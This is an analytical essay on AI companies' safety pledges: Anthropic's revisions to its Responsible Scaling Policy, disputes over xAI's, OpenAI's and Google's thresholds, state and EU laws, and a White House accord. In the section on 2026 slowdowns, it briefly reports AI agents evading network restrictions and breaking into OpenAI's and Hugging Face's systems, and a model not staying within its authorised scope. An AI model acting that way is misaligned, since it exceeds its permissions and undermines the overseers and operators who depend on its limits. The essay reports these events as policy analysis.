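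Böhringer doubts that voluntary agreements achieve much unless regulators negotiate demanding goals, and argues that evaluators have to compare an agreement with what would have happened without it. Evaluators often lack the data to do this. The European Environment Agency found an improvement under the agreements it examined, but there was too little monitoring to tell whether the agreements had caused it, and existing regulations could have been responsible.

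Comparing members with non-members can still mislead, because firms choose whether to join. If cleaner firms join, a useless programme can look effective. In Responsible Care, the dirtier firms joined. Dirty firms usually improved faster, so this should have made the programme look better than it was. King and Lenox adjusted for how dirty each firm was at the start and still found no benefit.

Their comparison could still be unfair to the programme in another way. They suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If those firms cleaned up as a result, the programme reduced pollution even though its members did no better than non-members.

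A competitor that only wants to know what a firm will do can rely on a promise that costs the firm almost nothing to keep, but a regulator deciding whether to delay a law should give the firm no credit for such a promise. Neither would learn much from PSA's promise of 150 grams about whether PSA would keep one that required it to scrap a profitable model.

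## What has happened to AI companies' safety thresholds?

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, made a potentially costly promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company would need before its models reached them. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

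Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank because, as Anthropic (2026) later explained, it could not yet tell which safeguards would suit models several generations away. The pledge was therefore most precise about the safeguards that would come first and cost least.

### Early revisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but changed some of the thresholds for requiring stricter ones. Under the first version, a model that could replicate and adapt on its own would automatically have required the stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. Under the 2024 version, it would lead only to more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level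 it originally considered, did not call for ASL-3.

Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It admitted at the time that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and that some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, which is probably right, but it was assessing its own lapses, and it then extended the deadline it had missed.

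Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the main promise but narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month, May 2025. The timing invites suspicion because the standard became easier to meet just as it began to apply. Anthropic explained that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a publicly available model than to obtain a stolen one.

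The threshold did change Anthropic's behavior, however. The company was not certain that its models had crossed it, but adopted the safeguards anyway, including software that blocks dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. This is the best example of an AI threshold working as intended, though it comes from Anthropic's own account, which describes the cost as reasonable.

### Dropping the promise to pause

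Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic no longer promises to stop whenever it lacks adequate safeguards. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. It says of the recommended measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* report that Jared Kaplan, the company's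 chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Two of Anthropic's other reasons concern the thresholds themselves. First, its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Second, some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. The research organisation RAND had judged its own strictest standard for protecting a model "currently not possible".

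In a passage Gallagher quotes, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that under the old rules Anthropic faced "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A company that found it had crossed a threshold might have to slow down while its rivals kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

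In the two-firm game, everyone can see whether B has released its product. A developer that measures its own models can avoid its commitment less visibly, by concluding that they are still some way from the threshold. When the tests are ambiguous, even its own staff may be unable to tell whether that conclusion is an honest judgement or a breach. A penalty for crossing the threshold would make the problem worse unless someone else measured the models.

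Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard safety policies that became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns, so even a company founded with safety in mind would have to behave like a profit maximiser.

Anthropic's stated position is closer to firm A's, which releases because it expects B to release. But A knows B's payoffs, whereas Anthropic was predicting what its rivals would do and acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It also claimed that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. In Gan's model of three labs, however, one lab's restraint reduces the danger, though by much less than a common rule would. Anthropic could reply that the model leaves out a leading lab's influence on other companies and on governments. That may be true,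 but Anthropic has an obvious reason to believe it if it wants to stay in the race.

Whether this was a breach depends on what people thought Anthropic had promised. The company had always called the policy a living document, and it published each change. But the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic's right to amend the policy would have done little to reassure a rival that had relied on the pause.

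### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the pause with three commitments that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
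| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these conditional promises covers the case where several companies are at similar stages of AI development and at least one is careless, which is when a company would lose the most by keeping a promise to stop. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it may pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not commit it to pausing. The conditional promises remain in an appendix to version 3.4 (July 2026).

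The promise in the second row resembles a matching commitment, but it has no penalty. It is also hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, all four would provide it only 41% of the time. If every company adopted the same rule, each could wait for the others to provide evidence first.

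AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' conduct, recommends that labs make conditional promises about measures that are worthwhile only if every leading lab takes them, and that each lab explain how the others could give it the assurance it needs. Anthropic says only that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a condition to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. One careless rival can free either OpenAI or Anthropic from its commitment, but OpenAI's restraint applies by default, while the obligation in Anthropic's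 second promise begins only when every relevant rival is careful.

### The Seoul commitments and compliance

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could later weaken them without clearly breaking the promise.

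Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, describes several disputed cases. One involves Elon Musk's company xAI, which published its full safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. In the framework, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit.

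OpenAI classified its GPT-5.3-Codex model as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026. Critics said that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Google released an upgraded reasoning mode that more than doubled its predecessor's score on one benchmark. It at first pointed to its evaluations of the earlier model, and later said it had run additional tests.

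The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and readers may disagree with its view of the OpenAI and Google cases. xAI's conduct is harder to defend because the company set a numerical threshold and then exceeded it. It had little defense except to dispute what the rule covered.

Jennifer Wang and co-authors made a broader comparison in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments that companies made in 2023 into detailed indicators and scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for securing model weights (the numbers that let anyone who has them run a model) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

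A company that scored zero may protect its weights well without disclosing it, but a competitor would find it just as hard to tell. The White House commitments also did not ask anyone to stop developing a model, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of whether a company would keep a promise to stop.

### Money spent and money promised

Anthropic's sunk costs include about $7.3 billion spent on computing in 2025 and another $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026), which draws on reports of leaked drafts of the company's IPO prospectus.

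Anthropic's contracts for future computing are far larger, and most of them seem to date from around the time it dropped the pause or later. The news site The Information estimated that Anthropic had made agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026 (reported in Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). An amended prospectus in November listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

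These totals are calculated on different bases, so they should not be added together. They also combine costs that Anthropic can still avoid with costs it cannot. Reuters reported in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, of which about 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Roughly $415 billion was therefore effectively sunk, although Anthropic had not yet paid it, and the company could still avoid the remaining $100 billion or so.

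Anthropic has computers that it must pay for even if it pauses, but it can put them to other uses. Anthropic says it runs its computing as one shared pool and that customers want more than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of its computing bill went on serving customers. If it postpones a training run, it can sell some of the spare capacity, so a short delay would probably hurt it mainly by letting rivals gain ground.

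Anthropic might not be able to afford a long delay. It owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026 and has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), so it could meet that year's payments without selling anything. But it expects its obligations to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year, and its customers are free to leave, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If it stopped improving its models for two years, it might end up like the indebted firm described earlier, which can pay its lender only by breaking its pledge.

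Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the capital behind AI "will not let the companies slow down". The conclusion is too strong for a delay of weeks, which Anthropic can plainly afford, but more plausible for the open-ended pause that the company promised in 2023, when it owed much less.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Both companies still held back in 2026. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so (Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*).

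OpenAI slowed down after a serious failure. Between May and July, AI agents in its internal training and tests evaded network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the end of the month, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). After another incident in September, it paused training of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

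In June, Anthropic called for a way for governments and leading developers to slow or pause AI development together. It said participants would need a credible way to show they had slowed, but gave few specifics, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine.

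Amodei went further in September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Letting evaluators in does not slow a company down, so this promise was much less demanding than the one Anthropic had withdrawn in February. But the evaluators' access could make a later promise to slow down easier to check.

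Anthropic then delayed its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law and described steps the company had taken voluntarily. It had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January so that it could better protect the weights and improve the model's behaviour. It was also moving more than a hundred technical staff to safety and related work, on top of dozens already moved (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

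After training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei, its chief executive, wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest he proposes, as one would expect of a firm that loses ground to competitors by waiting alone.

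Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also released new versions of two of its most advanced models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But it later paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

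Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. Anthropic probably didn't invent the postponement, because its prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, and false statements to investors carry legal risk. But the prospectus doesn't show how long Anthropic would have taken without the new safety work.

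### Why the companies held back

The February revision dropped Anthropic's promise to pause, so it is hard to credit that promise with what the company did afterwards. Anthropic held Mythos back mostly after the revision. The new promise to delay while it has a clear lead might have played a part, but Amodei presents the choice as one that fitted the company's mission. He also describes the November delay as voluntary. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of its policy shortly before the listing, so the policy was still in use.

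OpenAI's own interest in avoiding accidents explains its conduct well. Its agents had broken into its own systems, and a model that exceeds its authority is a danger to the company selling it. OpenAI would have had reason to stop and make repairs even if it had never published a framework. Self-interest also explains some of Anthropic's delay, because anyone who stole its model weights would have its most valuable product. But Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic could want to protect itself and still be sincerely concerned about everyone else.

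The timing of Anthropic's policy changes is consistent with fear of regulation. When it weakened its policy in February, it complained that governments had lost interest in AI safety. In November it announced new restraint as the Democrats prepared to take control of Congress in January. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* noted the coincidence. Segerson and Miceli's model predicts that firms will promise more when a law is more likely. But AI models had also become more capable and the accidents more serious over the same months, so the timing alone is weak evidence that fear of regulation caused the change.

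Amodei's proposal doesn't look like an attempt to avoid a law either. He wants regulators to be able to block training and states to remain free, in many areas, to set stricter rules than the federal government. But a company may welcome a law that suits it. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that such rules would let established labs keep others out. Firm A's preference for weak penalties shows why the details matter when a leader supports regulation.

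The rise of about 5% in Anthropic's shares on the day of the November essay is weak evidence that investors saw no great cost in the delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, and investors had known about a delay since October.

Cases in which the explanations predict different behaviour would be better evidence. If Congress abandons AI legislation and Anthropic keeps its 14-day wait, fear of regulation becomes a weaker explanation. If the company secures its weights but extends the delay because outsiders could still misuse the model, self-protection also becomes a weaker explanation. Self-protection would become a stronger explanation if a company resumed training as soon as its own systems were safe, whatever the danger to others.

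Showing that a pledge restrained a company would require a threshold the company stated in advance, an outside finding that its model had crossed it, and a delay that continued while a rival took its customers. It would also help to compare that company with one that faced the same danger but had made no promise. The new evaluators could collect some of this evidence now by recording each planned training date, and the conditions for starting, before the company knows whether it will meet them.

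## Do present laws and accords make AI safety pledges binding?

Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it reviews those safeguards before a release.

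A company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't comply or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A company can defend a misleading statement by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith, but the act has no such defence for breaking the framework. The lack of this defence could matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, which arose weeks after the law took effect, because a court need not accept OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

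The act doesn't specify where a company must set its thresholds or require it to stop when it reaches them, so a company that promises only to consider a pause has very little to comply with.

New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach from January 2027. It applies to companies of the same size and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

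### A promise that the company can rewrite

Under SB 53, a company may change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Illinois has adopted the same rule.

In the two-firm game, a fine above 3 would stop B from breaking its pledge. But if B can withdraw the pledge without losing anything, it will do that first and then release its product, so raising the maximum penalty would not stop it.

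The law makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, because the company must either follow its framework or disclose that it has changed it. Rivals should therefore learn of a weaker framework within 30 days. It is less clear whether a company can act on a change before publishing it. A company might weaken its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the company had to follow the version on its website until then.

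A rule requiring notice before the change would be stronger, but neither California nor Illinois has one. Suppose B had to announce a weaker framework three months before relying on it, giving A time to prepare its own release. Both firms would then release together, so B would get 4 instead of 9 by abandoning its pledge. It gets 6 by keeping the pledge, so B would do so even without a fine. A would need to be free to respond, which it could ensure by promising in its own framework to hold only while B did.

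### Could these laws discourage strong pledges?

A company that has to follow its framework may promise less. Suppose a strict pledge is worth 2 to an honest company because it attracts customers, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the promised safeguard will prove impossible to build. If the company would then lose 30, its expected loss is 3, so it doesn't make the pledge. If it could instead rewrite the pledge and lose only 5 from embarrassment, its expected loss would be 0.5, and it would make the pledge. The right to rewrite therefore makes strong pledges more common but less reliable.

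Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing is consistent with an attempt to avoid legal risk, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and a $1 million fine would hardly worry it. An official finding that it had broken a promise might worry it more. If several developers replaced precise thresholds with vague ones shortly before the New York and Illinois duties began, that would be better evidence that the laws discourage precise commitments.

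### Who checks

California's attorney general depends heavily on what companies and their employees report. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so inside the company. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final act only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors.

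Illinois will be the first state to require audits. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027, but developers do not have to follow a framework or hire an auditor until a year later. The law firm Cooley (2026) calls the audits a significant change from self-reported compliance. According to Latham & Watkins, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material deviation from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

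An annual audit may come too late to protect a rival. A breach soon after one audit could stay hidden for more than a year, while leading American labs are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. The auditor also judges the company against a framework the company wrote. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

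### A duty that the company does not write

The EU AI Act imposes some duties regardless of what a company has promised. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk.

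Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking these rules. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it.

The EU AI Act's duty to mitigate risk leaves room for judgement. Companies can use an EU code of practice to show that they comply, and its signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they find the risks acceptable. Signatories propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so they write part of the standard themselves. But a company that weakened its criteria would still have to satisfy the act, and the Commission could disagree with its judgement.

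| Law | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum fine | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | From January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Adopt and publish a safety framework | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit | Outside auditor and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Framework and audit from January 2028 |
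| EU AI Act | Assess and mitigate systemic risk | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

### Fines and the gain from an early release

Suppose a developer earns $67 billion a year, about Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, and breaks its framework by releasing a model early. The early release raises its revenue by a fixed percentage until the date when it could have released the model without breaking the framework, and has no effect afterwards. Half of the extra revenue remains after running costs. For the EU fine, suppose the developer also earned $67 billion in the previous year.

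| Head start | Increase in revenue during that time | Gain | Compared with California's $1 million maximum | Compared with the EU's $2.01 billion maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 2% | $56 million | 56 times | 3% |
| 3 months | 5% | $419 million | 419 times | 21% |
| 6 months | 20% | $3.35 billion | 3,350 times | 167% |

The increases in revenue are guesses, but better estimates would hardly change the conclusion, because the California fine equals only about eight minutes of the developer's revenue. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would exceed the gain from a three-month head start only if the early release raised revenue by less than about 0.012%.

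Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The original maximum would also have been too small in every row. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so the attorney general might try to count each day separately. That would bring the maximum for three months to about $91 million, still far below the $419 million gain.

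The EU fine could deter the three-month breach if the developer saw more than a 21% chance of paying the maximum. This threshold is the same for any company with steady turnover above €500 million, because the gain and the fine both grow with revenue. It is higher for a fast-growing company, because the fine depends on the previous year's turnover. If the developer's revenue had tripled in a year, the threshold would be 62.5%.

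No fine allowed by these laws would outweigh the gain in the last row, but the Commission's power to withdraw a model might. Like the US nuclear regulator, the Commission can stop a company from earning money with what it has built. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU and all of that depended on the model, withdrawal would cost it about $1.1 billion in revenue a month.

These figures leave out the staff and customers a company might lose after an official finding that it had broken its framework. They also leave out any lasting lead that an early release might bring.

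### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, summarises the one-page document's four commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and prevent them from hacking other systems, to have an internal team check that these controls work, to hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the results.

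Trump's "super intelligence" accord has no penalties. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define independence or say who is qualified to be an auditor. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might assess controls it helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points undefined. The Illinois law, by contrast, prohibits financial interests between auditor and developer. The accord also doesn't specify a common testing method, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*.

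In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Members of the administration's AI task force met the accord's signatories on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January.

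The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them. A signatory could make its commitments enforceable by copying them into the framework it publishes under California law, though it could later remove them.

### Safer development at the same speed

The accord doesn't cover development speed, so Gan expects labs to race as before. Audits could make development safer by leading labs to do more safety research, but the labs might speed up in response.

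Gan tests this by requiring all three labs in the model to spend a larger share of their computing power on safety.

| Share spent on safety | Share racing labs spend on capability research | Probability of catastrophe when labs race | Probability under a common rule on research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

More safety work makes fast development less dangerous, so a lab has less reason to delay. If audits instead made each hour of safety research more productive, labs would develop faster, which would offset between 26% and 34% of the improvement.

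In the last row of the table, labs use all their remaining computing power for research and serve no customers. Real labs need revenue from customers, so they would probably speed up less. Even in that row, the risk falls to 54%, slightly lower than the 57% that one lab achieves in the same model by almost stopping its capability research. But the accord doesn't oblige any company to spend more on safety.

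Audits might also help rivals see a breach, a benefit that Gan's calculations do not cover. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster detection can make pacing possible, so an auditor could help by promptly announcing when an AI model had reached a stated threshold or when a company had started a large training run. Under the accord, however, the auditor reports to the company's own board committee, and Gan notes that nobody has to publish the results.

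Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most labs, outsiders can ask questions, give warnings or publish their findings, but cannot stop anything. They note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised banks before a statute made it binding. The accord could develop the same way, and its text allows the commitments to be made law. But as Gan argues, such a law would still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

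### Developers beyond the law's reach

State laws can apply to companies based elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the California, New York and Illinois laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. But an attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no American assets. A government-funded lab could also build powerful models while earning less than the $500 million that triggers the main duties. If such a lab kept racing, other labs would have less reason to slow down.

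Federal law could also weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where SB 53 strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Illinois can let a developer follow federal rules or guidance in place of the state's requirements if the state considers them substantially equivalent.

A competitor that slowed down because it trusted a rival's framework cannot enforce that framework. The New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and in California only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty. But the firms cannot release each other from the obligation, whereas they could if they had made the promise only to each other.

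### May rivals agree to slow down?

A contract between rivals could set much larger penalties than these laws do, but it might be illegal. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, including competition in research. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the country's main carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

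AI developers could argue that their agreement protects the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers similarly defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. Developers who defended a joint slowdown by arguing that racing is dangerous would face the same objection.

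A shared standard for testing dangerous capabilities would probably be easier to defend in court than an agreed release date, which would keep better products from customers. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting activities receive a "rule of reason" assessment, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan suggests treating standards for the pace of research differently from agreements on price or output, but acknowledges that the model does not prove an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

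The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Gan notes that doing so may itself raise antitrust concerns. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Companies may therefore find it easier to learn in advance which standards the government would accept, but customers or competitors could still sue.

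Developers could instead each separately write a matching commitment into their own frameworks. California could fine a developer that broke its commitment while it was in force. The companies could not safely negotiate the terms with each other, since an authority might treat coordinated promises as an agreement. A law limiting every developer's pace would avoid this problem, and no developer could rewrite it.
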